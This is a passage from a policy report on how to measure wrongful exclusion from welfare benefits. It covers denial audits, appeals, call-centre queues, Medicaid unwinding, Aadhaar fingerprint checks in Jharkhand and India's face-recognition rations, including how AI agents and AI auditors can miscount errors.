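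If the cleaner earned too much but her letter gave the wrong reason, her case would count as an error even though she was not entitled. A badly worded standard letter could therefore push a state's rate close to 100% even if the state excluded no one who qualified. This is one reason to be careful about calling Georgia nearly twelve times as bad as South Dakota.

The 17% figure is a better guide to wrongful exclusion, but it may be too low. Reviewers also found faults in 17% of requests for verification and 17% of notices about missed interviews. Suppose the cleaner qualified, but the agency's letter did not make clear which payslip it wanted. She sends the wrong one, and the agency refuses her for missing evidence. A reviewer could reasonably mark the refusal as accurate and the request as faulty, even though the faulty request caused a wrongful exclusion. A denial audit should therefore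 record separately whether the person was entitled, whether the agency followed the procedure, and whether any procedural fault caused the refusal.

The New Mexico Health Care Authority's *FFY 2025 SNAP Performance Report* (2026) counts errors in 139 of 811 cases, or 17.14%, in fiscal 2025. The federal figure for the state was 53.56% the year before. A drop this large in one year may partly reflect differences between the state's own count and the federal one. Among the errors, the state sent 15 notices to the wrong address and issued 14 late denials because it had not processed the application in time. In a few other cases, it refused or cut off a household for not providing a document that the state already had. Software that checks addresses and incoming documents could prevent some of these mistakes.

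States watch the payment error rate more closely because of the money at stake. It was 10.62% nationally in fiscal 2025 (USDA, 2026).

### Missing replies and mistaken auditors

A confidence interval accounts for sampling error but not for auditors' mistakes in judging individual cases. The most likely cause of these mistakes is that the claimant doesn't respond. People who were denied may have moved or found work, and many see no reason to answer the agency's questions. In the unemployment audit, between 43% and 57% of denied-claim investigations in 2023 went ahead without a claimant interview. The Department of Labor reported a range of 41% to 56% for 2024. Investigators still completed nearly all of these cases, using agency records and information from employers and others.

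The Department considers the resulting bias insignificant because investigators have so many other sources, but its own payment audits give some reason for doubt. Investigators found errors in 25.04% of paid cases where the claimant did not respond, compared with 13.95% where the claimant did. Part of this difference may arise because failing to respond can itself affect eligibility. For denials, the bias probably favours the agency, because without the claimant's account of why she left her job, the auditor has to rely largely on her former employer and the agency that refused her.

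The effect could be large. Suppose the auditors in the running example reached the people in 200 of the 400 audited denials for missing evidence and found that 70 had been wrongly refused. Suppose also that they settled the other 200 cases from records and found 30 wrong. If the people they didn't reach were wrongly refused as often as those they did, the true share of wrongful denials for this type would be 35% instead of 25%. The overall share would rise to 25.7%, above the interval's upper end of 22.6%.

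To find out, the agency could choose 50 of the 200 people who did not respond at random and visit them. If 15 of the 50 were entitled, this would imply 60 of the 200, twice the number the records had shown. The overall estimate would become 24.3%, with a wider margin because each person visited represents four. Telephone calls are cheaper than visits but can miss things. In a 1991 pilot in four states, telephone audits of payments cost about half as much as audits in person, but in three of those states they found only 60% as much overpayment. The pilot did not cover denials, but a similar shortfall there would matter because fewer than 1% of denied-claim audits in 2023 included an interview in person.

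Auditors also misread rules and believe the wrong person. Suppose they uphold 10% of wrongful denials and condemn 5% of correct ones. If the true share is 20%, they will report 0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 5% = 22%, which is not far off. But if the true share is 2%, they will report 6.7%. As an agent improves, an increasing part of its measured error rate can consist of the auditors' own mistakes. The agency can estimate these by having a senior panel investigate some of the cases again, including ones where the first auditor upheld the refusal. It can then correct the reported share:

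True share = (reported share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

With the figures above, (22% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) gives back 20%.

Some cases may have no agreed answer, since two competent reviewers can disagree about whether a worker had good cause to quit. Having two people judge the same cases independently shows how often they disagree, but the raw agreement rate is misleading because some agreement happens by chance. If each reviewer called 20% of denials wrong at random, they would still agree 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. In this example, 90% agreement would give a kappa of (90 − 68) ÷ (100 − 68), or about 0.69.

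The agency also has to decide whose view counts when the auditor and officials disagree. In the unemployment audit, a case still counts as an improper denial if officials refuse a claimant, later grant benefits and then reverse the grant, but the auditor disagrees with the reversal. Audits of payments do not count the equivalent disagreements as errors. An agency should publish the number of disputed cases separately, so that readers can see how much the result depends on this choice.

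### AI models as auditors

Because investigations are slow, an agency may want a language model to do them. A model could reread all 35,000 files, which would remove sampling error. But if it resembles the agent that made the decisions, it may misread the same rule or overlook the same kind of document. In *Confidently Wrong*, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same wrong answer about the veteran three times, so a fourth copy auditing the case would probably have upheld the refusal. A model from another company may make different mistakes, but the agency has to test this, since the two models may have learned from much the same text. Any model that only rereads files will also miss evidence that was never added to them, such as a payslip.

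Suppose the auditing model marks 3,500 of the 35,000 denials as wrong. It is right about 2,800 of them but misses another 4,200 wrongful denials. The agency would report a wrongful-denial share of 10%, half the true figure, with no margin of error to show that the figure might be off. Checking how often the model agrees with human auditors would not expose the problem either. In the sample of 1,200, a model that upheld every denial would agree with the human verdicts 82% of the time without finding a single wrongful denial. The more useful test is what fraction the model catches of the 220 wrongful denials that people found.

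The same unreliable model can still make a human audit more productive. The agency could have people investigate a random 400 of the 3,500 denials that the model flags as doubtful and a random 800 of the 31,500 that it classifies as correct. They would find about 320 wrongful denials in the first group and 107 in the second. Weighting the two groups by size gives the correct wrongful denial rate of 20%, with a margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points, and the estimate would remain unbiased however inaccurate the model was. The same 1,200 investigations would also identify 427 wrongly refused people instead of 220.

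## Counting people whom appeals and denial records miss

Appeals cover only the cases that applicants choose to contest. An agency that finds random audits too expensive may still use them, because reviewers have already re-examined those cases and recorded a verdict. For example, Medicare Advantage plans, the private health plans that 33 million older and disabled Americans use instead of the government's own Medicare cover, require advance approval for many expensive services. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by a health policy research group, counts 4.1 million requests that insurers refused in whole or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part.

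It is tempting to conclude that four in five denials were wrong. But out of every 1,000 denials, about 93 led to a successful appeal and 22 to a failed one, and nobody appealed the other 885. If none of those 885 would have succeeded, appeals would have reversed 9.3% of all denials. If all of them would have, the figure is 97.8%:

Lowest possible share = 0.115 × 0.807 = 9.3%

Highest possible share = (0.115 × 0.807) + 0.885 = 97.8%

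Neither extreme is likely, but the appeal figures cannot narrow the range without evidence on how people who appealed differed from those who did not.

### Who appeals, and what a reversal means

Appeal rates ranged from 1.6% of denials at the insurer Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS Health. They also vary by service. KFF gives figures for traditional Medicare in 2022, from which the last column follows by multiplication:

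| Service | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |
| Hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5% |
| Medical equipment | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |

Appeals over equipment succeeded most often, yet the share of denials reversed was lowest for equipment. Perhaps people appealed over a wheelchair only when they had a very strong case, while ambulance companies, which bill for repeated trips, appealed routinely. Differences in who appeals will also affect any appeal figures from WISeR, a Medicare pilot that uses AI to review requests in six states.

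In the running example, 7,000 of the 35,000 people refused were entitled. Suppose 10% of them appeal, along with 1% of the 28,000 whom the agency rightly refused, and the appeal panel decides every case correctly. It will uphold 700 of 980 appeals, a success rate of 71%, although only 20% of denials were wrong. If clearer letters then lead 20% of the wrongly refused to appeal, and the rate among the rightly refused stays at 1%, the success rate rises to 83%. The agency has helped 700 more people, but its appeal figures look worse than before. They would have looked better if its letters had hidden the right to appeal.

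New documents make a reversal harder to interpret. KFF points out that some appeals may succeed because they supply paperwork missing from the original request. If an AI agent refuses the cleaner because her payslip is missing, and she wins by sending it, the agent read the file correctly. The refusal is still an exclusion error, but a clearer request for the payslip might prevent the next one, while training the agent to read files better would not. If she wins because her employer cut her hours again after the refusal, the original decision was right. For each reversal, the agency should record whether the decisive fact was already in the file, was true but missing from it, or arose later.

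A failed appeal does not prove that the denial was right. Ziegler's *AI-Generated Denials* describes Carol Clemens, a plaintiff in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth. According to the complaint, Clemens could not walk unaided when the insurer stopped paying for her stay in a nursing facility. It rejected her appeal a day later. She went home, fell within three days and returned to hospital with a severe brain bleed. The plaintiffs allege that the company used AI in place of medical professionals' judgement. An appeal to the same company may do little to correct that.

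Appeals can still correct individual cases, and a run of reversals under one rule can warn an agency of a fault months before an audit does. Reversed cases are also good test questions for the next version of an agent, as long as nobody treats its score on them as an error rate. But the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who studied American disability insurance, argued that burdensome appeals reveal only a small fraction of an agency's mistakes. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) applies his argument for continuous monitoring to people who lose a claim before anyone has considered its merits.

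### Missouri's telephone queue

Missouri had federal permission to make food-aid applicants phone for their interview instead of giving them an appointment. Applicants had to complete the interview within 30 days of applying. In the lawsuit *Holmes v. Knodell*, one plaintiff described dialling ten times in three days. Callers hung up on 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue. Nearly half of the state's denials were procedural. The judge ruled that the state had violated due process because receiving aid depended on getting through by phone. In Los Angeles, about 30% of denials were also procedural in 2018–2019.

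People who need food aid usually call again after hanging up, but Erlang-A, the standard formula for staffing call centres, assumes that callers who hang up never return, so each hang-up shortens the queue. In Daw and colleagues' model, some callers redial within hours and others after days, callers who reach a worker may have to ring back with more documents, and successful applicants return months later to renew. A few give up permanently, and these are the model's procedural denials.

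When the centre is overloaded and the queue has settled at a steady length, the number lost each day is:

People lost = new applicants − (successful interviews × share of recipients who leave instead of renewing)

Suppose 100 new applicants call each day, staff complete 200 successful interviews, and 30% of recipients leave the programme between renewals. The other 70% come back, so renewals take up 140 of the 200 interviews. That leaves 60 interviews for new applicants, and the other 40 applicants give up. If callers were more patient, they would wait longer, but staff could still serve only 60 new applicants a day. If recipients renewed yearly instead of every six months, and left the programme at the same rate over time, about 46% would leave between renewals. Staff could then interview 92 new applicants a day, and only 8 would give up.

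By the same formula, an AI assistant that halved the length of each phone call would help as much as doubling the staff, but only if the same share of calls ended with a completed case. If that share also halved, just as many people would give up as before.

The researchers fitted the model to daily reports that the state had disclosed in court, covering four call centres between September 2021 and December 2023. Callers abandoned 54.5% of calls overall. One centre with 52 staff received about 2,900 calls a day, and callers who got through had waited almost two hours. The best fit implies that only about 620 of these calls came from new applicants. Bringing the average wait there below a minute would take 125 staff according to the standard formula and 194 according to the new model. This centre is a better guide than the small one that produced the paper's largest discrepancy, where the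 standard formula falls 84% short. Callers to the small centre waited only about four minutes, and the formula fitted its data badly.

Missouri's data did not track individual callers, so the researchers had to try a range of assumptions about how many redialled and how many gave up. They also cannot tell from their model whether a particular caller got through within 30 days, so they treat its count of lost callers as a lower bound on procedural denials. They cannot use the model to determine how many of those callers qualified.

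### Indiana's automated counties

Researchers can also count lost claimants by comparing places with and without a new system. Indiana made this possible in 2007 when it hired IBM to process welfare claims. An online form, call centres and a computerised queue of tasks replaced local caseworkers, although the state still made the final decisions on eligibility. Applicants spoke to a different operator on each call, and one missing document could be enough for a denial. By early 2009, the system had lost nearly 283,000 documents.

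Twelve counties switched in October 2007, 27 in March 2008 and 20 in May 2008. The state then halted the rollout, leaving 33 counties under the old system. In *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, Wu and Meyer (2023) compared changes in enrolment in the automated counties with changes in the rest. They left out the two most populous counties as unsuitable for comparison. The method works only if enrolment in the two groups would have followed the same path without automation. Food-aid enrolment in the two groups had moved in parallel for 18 years, and their unemployment rates followed similar trends through the recession that began soon after the rollout.

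One year after automation, enrolment was lower than in the comparison counties by 15% in food aid, 24% in cash assistance for families and 4% in Medicaid. A before-and-after count would have missed much of this effect, because the recession was driving enrolment up. Six months after the switch, the rate of food-aid receipt in the second and third groups of counties had fallen by 3% or less. Four years after Indiana scrapped the system, Medicaid enrolment was still 2% lower in the counties that had used it.

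Cash assistance probably fell most because its recipients had to prove their eligibility most often. They renewed every six months and reported every change of income, while Medicaid recipients typically renewed once a year. To rule out the possibility that families on cash assistance were less able to cope, Wu and Meyer looked at people who were receiving all three benefits before the change. Over three years, their enrolment fell by 11.5% in cash assistance, 4.2% in food aid and almost not at all in Medicaid.

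Linked tax records showed that people who dropped out of food aid in the automated counties had 7.9% lower past incomes than people who dropped out elsewhere, and were more likely to be disabled. New recipients in the automated counties were 8.9% poorer than new recipients elsewhere, which suggests that the system had mostly deterred better-off applicants. An average over everyone on the programme would have hidden that the system was also pushing out some of the poorest.

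The study measured need but did not check each household's eligibility. Some of the people the system kept out were probably ineligible, since Indiana's rate of food-aid overpayments fell sharply after 2008 compared with the national rate. However, those figures cover the whole state and can't be separated out for the automated counties. Wrongful exclusion is the more likely explanation for people who lost aid they were already receiving. They were poorer than people who leave aid usually are, and they had been receiving larger benefits. New enrolment in food aid also recovered after two quarters, probably because many of them came back.

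The people who drop out are not always the poorest. Unrath studied a quarterly report that California required from food-aid recipients, and he acknowledges that frequent checks may deter higher earners most. He still concludes that abolishing the report improved welfare, because the checks cost so much to run.

### Medicaid renewals after the pandemic

Paperwork closures happened on a far larger scale in 2023, when states resumed Medicaid renewals after a three-year pause. Tolbert and Corallo (2024), in *An Examination of Medicaid Renewal Outcomes and Enrollment Changes*, counted more than 25 million people who lost cover. Of these, 69% lost it for procedural reasons, which agrees with Propel's figure of 17 million. In *Medicaid and Children's Health Insurance*, GAO, Congress's audit office, later counted 26.8 million closures among 89 million completed reviews. About 70% of the closures,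 or nearly 19 million, were procedural, although the data may include two reviews of the same person and generally omit later reinstatements.

The denominator matters here too, as KFF notes. In North Carolina, 85% of the people who lost cover did so for procedural reasons, but the state removed only 13% of the people it reviewed, so procedural closures affected about 11% of those reviewed. If another state removed half of the people it reviewed, 60% of them for procedural reasons, its procedural share of removals would be lower than North Carolina's, but procedural closures would affect 30% of the people it reviewed.

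The number of people who return after losing cover is one clue to how many still qualified when they lost it. GAO found that about 14% of those who lost full cover between April and December 2023 had returned by March 2024. Earlier research cited in *US Coverage Changes During Medicaid Unwinding in 2023* found that one in five adults and more than one in three children return within six months of leaving.

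But many people who still qualify may never re-enrol. IHPI's *Medicaid unwinding's effects on dual-eligible individuals, mapped* summarises a University of Michigan study of people on low incomes who had both Medicare and Medicaid. Nearly one in seven lost Medicaid for at least a month, and fewer than a third of those regained it within six months. Many people with both types of coverage live on fixed incomes that are unlikely to rise above the limit, so failing to re-enrol is weak evidence that they no longer qualified.

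### Ways to find the people who dropped out

The cheapest method is to count how many people reach each step. Suppose 125,000 people start the invented agency's online form in a year and 100,000 submit it. An AI agent that conducts the application as a conversation could log the last question each person saw. These counts show where people leave but not whether they were entitled, since some leave after learning from the questions that they earn too much. They can also count a person twice if she starts on her phone and finishes at a library, and they omit anyone who never opened the form.

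The agency would learn much more by following up a random sample of the 25,000. If 40% were entitled and had given up because of the form, that would add 10,000 people to the 7,000 whom the agency wrongly refused. The exclusion rate would then be 17,000 ÷ 80,000, or 21%, instead of 10%. The follow-up would miss people who left no working phone number, and they may well have had the most trouble with the form.

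An agency needs only its own records to count people who return soon after their cases are closed. If it closes 10,000 cases at renewal and approves 2,000 of those people again within three months, most of the 2,000 were probably entitled throughout, though a few will have become eligible by losing a job in between. The larger bias is an undercount, because the method misses wrongly removed people who don't return that quickly. If only a third of them do, 2,000 returns could represent 6,000 wrongful closures. A system that made it harder to reapply would lower the count even if it wrongly removed just as many people.

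Matching drop-outs to tax or wage records covers people who never come back, but it can produce eligibility errors in either direction. A household with unrecorded cash earnings will look entitled when it is not. The cleaner, who lost half her hours in October, may appear to earn too much if the agency has only her annual income. Wage records also don't show who shares her household or what rent she pays. The match is most likely to fail for people whose names differ between databases.

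Household surveys can find entitled people who never applied, and researchers used one in the Indian state of Jharkhand to study fingerprint checks on food rations. Surveys can also follow people after they leave a programme, which administrative data do not do, as *Coverage and Access Changes During Medicaid Unwinding* notes. However, people misreport their benefits. Survey estimates of children's Medicaid enrolment ran nearly 20 points below official records while states had paused removals, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Medicaid Unwinding Drops Coverage for Millions but Uninsured Rate Remains Steady*. An agency that relied on those answers alone would count many covered children as excluded. Surveys also need large samples. If 2% of households have dropped out of a claim, interviewing 5,000 households will find only about 100 of them.

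With test applicants, the agency knows the right answer because it wrote the case. It can send the same entitled household through an AI agent hundreds of times, changing only the order of the documents or the wording of an answer. Outsiders can test access too. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office phoned the Social Security Administration every hour and found that only half of its calls reached a person. But testers have their papers ready, know what to say and don't lose pay while they wait, so tests will usually understate how many real applicants fail. The Internal Revenue Service once used test callers, but Daw and colleagues note that the callers' questions were artificial.

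The most direct evidence that people who dropped out were entitled to benefits comes from making the process easier for a random group and comparing approvals. In a Los Angeles trial, letting food-aid applicants phone for their interview whenever it suited them raised approvals by 6%. Officials still had to find each household eligible, so the extra approvals should have gone to eligible people whom the old procedure would have excluded. Missouri's experience with the same kind of interview suggests that it helps only where somebody answers the phone. Myerson, Espeseth and Dague (2025) found in *Navigating Medicaid* that a phone call after a postcard or text message raised Medicaid renewals by one percentage point. Such trials give a minimum count of wrongly excluded people, because they detect only those for whom the help was enough. In the Medicaid trial, more than 20% of the addresses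 or phone numbers were potentially wrong, so the reminders may not have reached some people.

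## Testing the identity check

An identity check can end a claim before anyone considers whether the person qualifies. When the cleaner sends the agency a photograph of her face, software compares it with the one on her identity card. The Progressive Policy Institute (2024), an American think tank, distinguishes this one-to-one comparison from police searches that compare one face with millions. The best evidence on how often genuine claimants fail such checks, and go without a benefit as a result, comes from India, where a subsidised food programme covers about 800 million people.

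### How a match works and how it fails

At enrolment, an office records a person's fingerprints or face and stores a template, which is a numerical summary of their features. Somebody then links that identity to the benefit record, for example by adding an identity number to the household's ration card. At each later visit, a scanner or camera captures the person's fingerprint or face again. Software compares the new capture with the template and produces a match score, and the person passes if the score reaches a threshold.

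Two captures of the same finger are never identical, because people press at different angles and cut their skin. The software therefore scores how closely a new capture matches the stored template, and accepts the person if the score reaches a threshold. A false non-match occurs when a genuine person scores below the threshold against her own template, and a false match occurs when an impostor's score reaches it. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. Suppose 100 of the invented agency's 100,000 applicants are impostors, and a stricter threshold lowers the share of impostors who pass from 5% to 1% but raises the share of genuine applicants who fail from 1% to 4%. The stricter threshold stops four more impostors and rejects about 3,000 more genuine people.

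Genuine people can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the match score:

| Failure | Example | What might fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Linking | The ration card has no identity number, or someone else's | Correcting the record |
| Capture | The scanner cannot read a worn fingertip | Another finger or another method |
| False non-match | The scanner reads the print, but the score is too low | A retry, a new enrolment or a lower threshold |
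| Network | The machine cannot reach the central database | An offline check |
| Device | The battery is flat or the app crashes | A repair or a spare |

An AI agent handling the claim may receive only the message "identity not confirmed", whichever of these has happened. Asking the cleaner to try again could work if the photograph was blurred, but it would not correct a wrong number in the database. A supplier's false non-match rate covers only one row of the table.

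### The Jharkhand experiment

India's Public Distribution System sells grain to households with ration cards at 80–90% below the market price. In August 2016, the state of Jharkhand began requiring a fingerprint scan at its ration shops. The scan used Aadhaar, the national identity number, which is tied to a person's fingerprints, irises and photograph. The dealer entered the ration card number into a machine, which listed the household members whose Aadhaar numbers were linked to the card. The person collecting the food then placed a finger on the scanner. After three failures, she could ask for a one-time code by text message. Household members without a linked number were not listed, so they failed the check without being scanned.

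For *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020), Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar worked with the state to randomise the order of the rollout across 132 sub-districts. Shops in 87 of them received the machines early, and the other 45 waited. The sample represented 15.1 million people. The economists surveyed a panel of 3,840 beneficiaries before the change and up to three times afterwards. They matched the answers to official records of the grain sent to each shop, to distinguish grain that the government had saved from grain that had disappeared between the warehouse and the household.

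In the areas still waiting for machines, 15% of beneficiaries received nothing in a typical month. The fingerprint check raised that share by 2.4 percentage points, which implies that nearly 300,000 people lost access. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 5 points. The average value of the food people received hardly changed, and theft did not fall. The cost of collecting rations, including people's time, rose by 17%, from 41 to 48 rupees a month. One reason was that wasted trips doubled, from 0.13 to 0.26 per household per month.

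The losses fell mainly on the 23% of households that had no linked Aadhaar number at the start. These households tended to be poorer and less educated than the rest, and their chance of receiving nothing rose by 10 percentage points. Averaged over all households, that is 2.3 points, nearly all of the overall rise.

Missing links therefore seem to have excluded more people than worn fingerprints did. Failed scans may also have excluded some households that already had a link, since the best estimate for them was a rise of 2.3 points, with a margin of about 3 points either way. The effects were no worse where the mobile signal was weak, so poor connections may have mattered less than many critics expected. *Aadhaar, biometrics, and the PDS in Jharkhand*, an r.i.c.e. article on the scheme, argues that the check needed several unreliable technologies to work at the same moment.

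### The later cut in grain supplies

Until July 2017, Jharkhand sent each shop enough grain for all its registered households every month, regardless of how much the dealer had handed out. The state then began deducting the grain that a dealer should still have had in stock according to the machine's records, which it called reconciliation. Suppose a dealer had handed out 85% of his allocation for eight months. On paper, he would have 120% of a month's supply left, so the state would send him nothing. If he had already sold the surplus, his customers could go without grain even if their fingerprints matched.

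In the first month, the share of beneficiaries receiving nothing rose by 13 percentage points in the areas that had received machines early and by 4.3 points in the other areas, where the records went back only about two months. The value of grain sent to shops fell by 37% in the early areas. About two-thirds of that fall came from a reduction in theft and other leakage, and the rest came from households receiving less grain.

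Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that this cut deprived between 1.2 and 1.7 million people of their rations. Including those excluded by the fingerprint check, 1.5 to 2 million people lost access at some point. The range is wide because the economists had to make assumptions about when the machines reached seven districts outside the experiment. A test of the scanner would have missed most of these people.

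Even the records of successful scans were unreliable. Households reported receiving less grain than the machines had recorded, perhaps because dealers could warn them that the next delivery would be smaller if they refused to sign for the full amount.

### What the two groups of economists dispute

The economists Drèze, Khera and Somanchi agree with Muralidharan and colleagues that the fingerprint check, on its own, excluded people and did not reduce theft. The three had earlier helped survey 890 Jharkhand households, and the survey paper described this result as "pain without gain". The two groups disagree about the grain cut. Drèze and colleagues object that public summaries of the research made the fall in leakage sound like a result of the randomised experiment, although the state had introduced reconciliation everywhere at once.

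Their best point is that the fall was temporary. The state was trying to recover grain that dealers had diverted in earlier months, and it suspended the policy after four months of complaints. The fall is therefore weak evidence of whether fingerprint records would reduce theft in ordinary use. They also describe how reconciliation could hurt a widow with rough fingerprints. Her dealer used to give her rice even when her scan failed, since he was not paying for it, but now every kilogram without a matching scan could reduce his next delivery.

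In their reply, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar accept that they should have made clear which results were experimental. Their best argument is that leakage fell abruptly in July 2017 for rice and wheat but not for sugar, salt and kerosene, which the state did not reconcile. The fall was also larger in areas randomly chosen to receive machines early. Nobody has offered another explanation for this pattern. They add that Drèze and colleagues accept the estimate of harm to households, which comes from the same method.

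The reply is convincing on whether leakage fell in 2017, but less so on what would have happened if the state had written off the dealers' old stocks. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that leakage would still have fallen, by 13.4% of the value of grain sent, without hurting households on average. They base this on differences between shops with larger and smaller recorded stocks during a chaotic four months. Dealers who faced monthly deductions for years might find other ways to pass the loss on. Both groups agree that how a government uses a check matters a great deal. Muralidharan and colleagues had earlier found no such harm from biometric smartcards in Andhra Pradesh, where staff could override a failed match.

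### Cancelled ration cards

Jharkhand was also deleting ration cards, many of which it described as fake. Between October 2016 and May 2018, it deleted 144,161 cards in the study districts, or 6% of the total, three times the proportion it had deleted in the previous two years. It deleted 36% of the cards without a linked Aadhaar number and 2% of those with one.

Muralidharan and colleagues sent survey teams to look for the households. They classed a card as fake only if the team could not find the household after at least two attempts and two neighbours confirmed that no such household existed. SabrangIndia's *90% of cancelled ration cards in Jharkhand genuine finds J-PAL study* reports that 26 of the 213 cancelled cards in the sample were fake. The other 187, or 88%, belonged to real households. Cards without a link were more likely to be fake than cards with one, so a missing link was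 a clue to fraud, but a very weak one.

The survey did not reassess eligibility, and some real households may not have been entitled to a card, so the share of cancellations that were exclusion errors may be somewhat below 88%. Drèze and colleagues think the difference is small, because most rural households in Jharkhand qualify and the cancellations had little to do with eligibility. They also report that officials did not tell the households about the cancellations. One of these households was the family of Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl who died in September 2017 after prolonged hunger. The state government of the time never accepted that hunger had killed anyone.

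ETV Bharat (2026) reports that governments across India removed 4.14 million ration cards in 2025, about 1.34 million of them in Haryana, and that official figures describe all of them as ineligible. Applying Jharkhand's 88% to these cards would be wrong, since states may have had better grounds for removing them. Visiting a random sample of a few hundred of the households would give a better estimate of how many were eligible. Authentication records can't provide one, because a family without a card has no reason to go to the scanner.

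### Face recognition for mothers and children

India now checks identity by face as well as by fingerprint. Its nutrition programme gives take-home rations to pregnant women, new mothers and young children through anganwadi centres, which provide childcare and food in villages and towns. Workers at the centres record their activities in a phone app, Poshan Tracker. The government piloted face recognition in the app in August 2024 and made it compulsory for these rations in July 2025.

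Each beneficiary enrols once, using Aadhaar, a code sent to a phone and an image of her face. The app can then match her face when she collects food each month, online or offline. Aadhaar records for children under five contain no biometrics, according to News Nation's *Face capturing, e-KYC completed for 75.12 per cent of eligible beneficiaries*, so for children up to six the app checks a parent or guardian instead. If a grandmother comes in the mother's place, the child could miss a ration even though the child's record is correct. For *In Andhra’s tribal Anganwadis, digital apps are adding to workers’ burdens*, Della Lena and Crispino interviewed seven workers and helpers, who described poor connections, limited access to phones and faults in the apps.

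The official share of children who receive take-home rations does not measure how well the face check works. Madhukalya (2026), in *2.79 crore anganwadi kids avail benefits of Take-Home Ration scheme*, reports that 52.68% of children, or 27.9 million, had received the benefit as of December 2025. The other 47% did not necessarily fail the face check, because a child can also miss a ration when the centre has no food, the family is away or a worker will not use the app, which unions across the country have resisted. The figures are also inconsistent, since 27.9 million is 59% of the 47.3 million children the article gives as the total.

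The second percentage is much higher. South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026) reports that 97.87% of 43.7 million active eligible beneficiaries had completed identity verification and face matching by June 2026, leaving 932,322 who had not. The minister said that beneficiaries need to complete this verification only once. The figure therefore seems to show how many people have enrolled successfully, and a woman who enrolled last August can still fail the check when she collects food in June. The figure also doesn't show whether the 932,322 went hungry, because some may have received food by another route.

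The success rate also depends on how many people are on the list. News Nation gives 49.1 million eligible beneficiaries in August 2025, 5.4 million more than the June 2026 figure. Many children will have outgrown the programme, but if workers removed people they could not verify, the success rate would rise without anyone new passing the check. Kashmir Life's *Over 3,100 Anganwadi Centres in Jammu Kashmir Using Offline Poshan Tracker Mode* cites another ministerial reply, with 47.0 million verified out of 48.1 million eligible. That eligible total is 4.4 million higher than the June figure, a difference almost five times the number of people the ministry lists as unverified in June.

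The ministry has not published the number of eligible people who received their food late, or not at all, because of the app, the face check or the phone codes. When two members of parliament asked for it in 2026, the minister instead gave the verification rate and a list of safeguards, including a helpline and a way for women to nominate someone to collect their food. The ministry has some of the data it would need, because the app records receipt as well as identity. IANS's *'Poshan Tracker' logs 8.93 crore beneficiaries, achieves nationwide coverage* (2026) reports that 55 million people received some form of supplementary nutrition on at least 15 days by the May count, a total that covers more than take-home rations. The ministry could compare individual receipts with failed or missing face matches to produce a list of people to call.

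### Failed attempts and people refused

Claims about Aadhaar as a whole often count each failed attempt as a person refused. Policy Circle's *Aadhaar authentication failures trigger an invisible exclusion crisis* states that 20.3 million of 312 million biometric checks fail each month, a rate of 6.5%, and that tens of millions of people are therefore denied access. The article cites no document for the monthly totals. It also gives a figure of roughly 96 million biometric checks a day, which would be about 2.9 billion a month, nine times the 312 million it reports.

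In August 2025, a member of India's parliament asked whether the government had surveyed how many genuine beneficiaries lose benefits because of biometric checks. The reply from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, *Issues in Biometric Verification of Aadhaar Cards* (2025), mentions no survey and gives no failure rate. It attributes fingerprint problems to old age and manual work, among other causes, and reports more than 130 billion authentications to date. It also says the law forbids organisations to refuse a service to people who cannot authenticate. But a legal ban is poor evidence that nobody is refused, because Jharkhand's ration shops had no effective way to override a failed check in 2017.

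In 2018, the head of the Aadhaar authority told India's Supreme Court that 88% of authentications for government services succeeded, down from 96.4% in 2013, as Biometric Update reported. The authority counted several attempts on the same day as a success if one of them worked. Some people whose authentication failed may have succeeded the next day or used another method, so the remaining 12% is not the share of people refused.

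Suppose 1,000 people visit a ration shop and the scanner records 120 failures. If 120 people each fail once and then pass, there are 1,120 attempts and everyone gets food. If 40 people each fail three times and the rest pass immediately, there are 1,080 attempts and 40 people leave with nothing, unless the shop has another way to serve them. About 11% of attempts fail in both cases.

### A test that follows people to the benefit

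A useful test starts with a random sample of people entitled to the benefit, including those whose records officials have recently deleted. A sample from the scanner's log would omit anyone who has stopped coming. The tester then follows each person for a full payment period and records every attempt, the reason for each failure and whether the benefit arrived. For 1,000 people due a ration, the results might look like this:

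| Outcome | People |
|---|---|
| Did not come to collect | 60 |
| Passed at the first attempt | 880 |
| Passed after one or more retries | 45 |
| Failed every attempt but received food another way | 5 |
| Failed every attempt and received nothing | 10 |

The check passed 925 of the 940 people who came, a success rate of 98.4% per person after all retries. But suppose interviews show that 15 of the people the shop recorded as served took no food home. Then 60 + 10 + 15, or 85 people in every 1,000, received nothing.

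Only some of those 85 lost their food because of the identity check. If 20 of the 60 absent people had given up after failing in earlier months, the check excluded 30 people, or 3%. The 15 who passed the check but received nothing probably lost their food to theft or an empty shop, so a better camera would not help them.

The agency should calculate these results separately by age and occupation, because fingerprints wear with age and manual work. It should also calculate a separate figure for pregnant women, because some cannot travel to a centre late in pregnancy and depend on someone else to collect for them. With 400 people in a group, a failure rate of 4% has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. For a young child, the tester should record whose face the app checked, because the child's age does not describe the adult who came to collect.

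An agency needs a comparison group to show what would have happened without the check. In Jharkhand, about 17% of people in the areas that introduced the check first received nothing in a typical month, but 15% would probably have received nothing even without it. An agency can create a comparison group by introducing a new check at randomly chosen offices first and surveying claimants at every office.

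The tester has to ask people whether they received the benefit. Muralidharan and colleagues recommend regularly phoning a representative sample of beneficiaries. The tester should visit people who have no phone or do not answer, because a person without a working phone cannot receive a one-time code when her fingerprint fails. The tester would ask the cleaner whether the money reached her account, and the agency can check her answer against its payment records.

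## Testing fraud flags

A claimant who passes the identity check can still be suspected of lying about her earnings, her savings or who lives with her. A fraud flag is a mark that a rule or model puts on a claim to send it for investigation or to stop payment. How much a flag harms an entitled person depends on what the agency does next, so a test has to track what happens to people after they are flagged.

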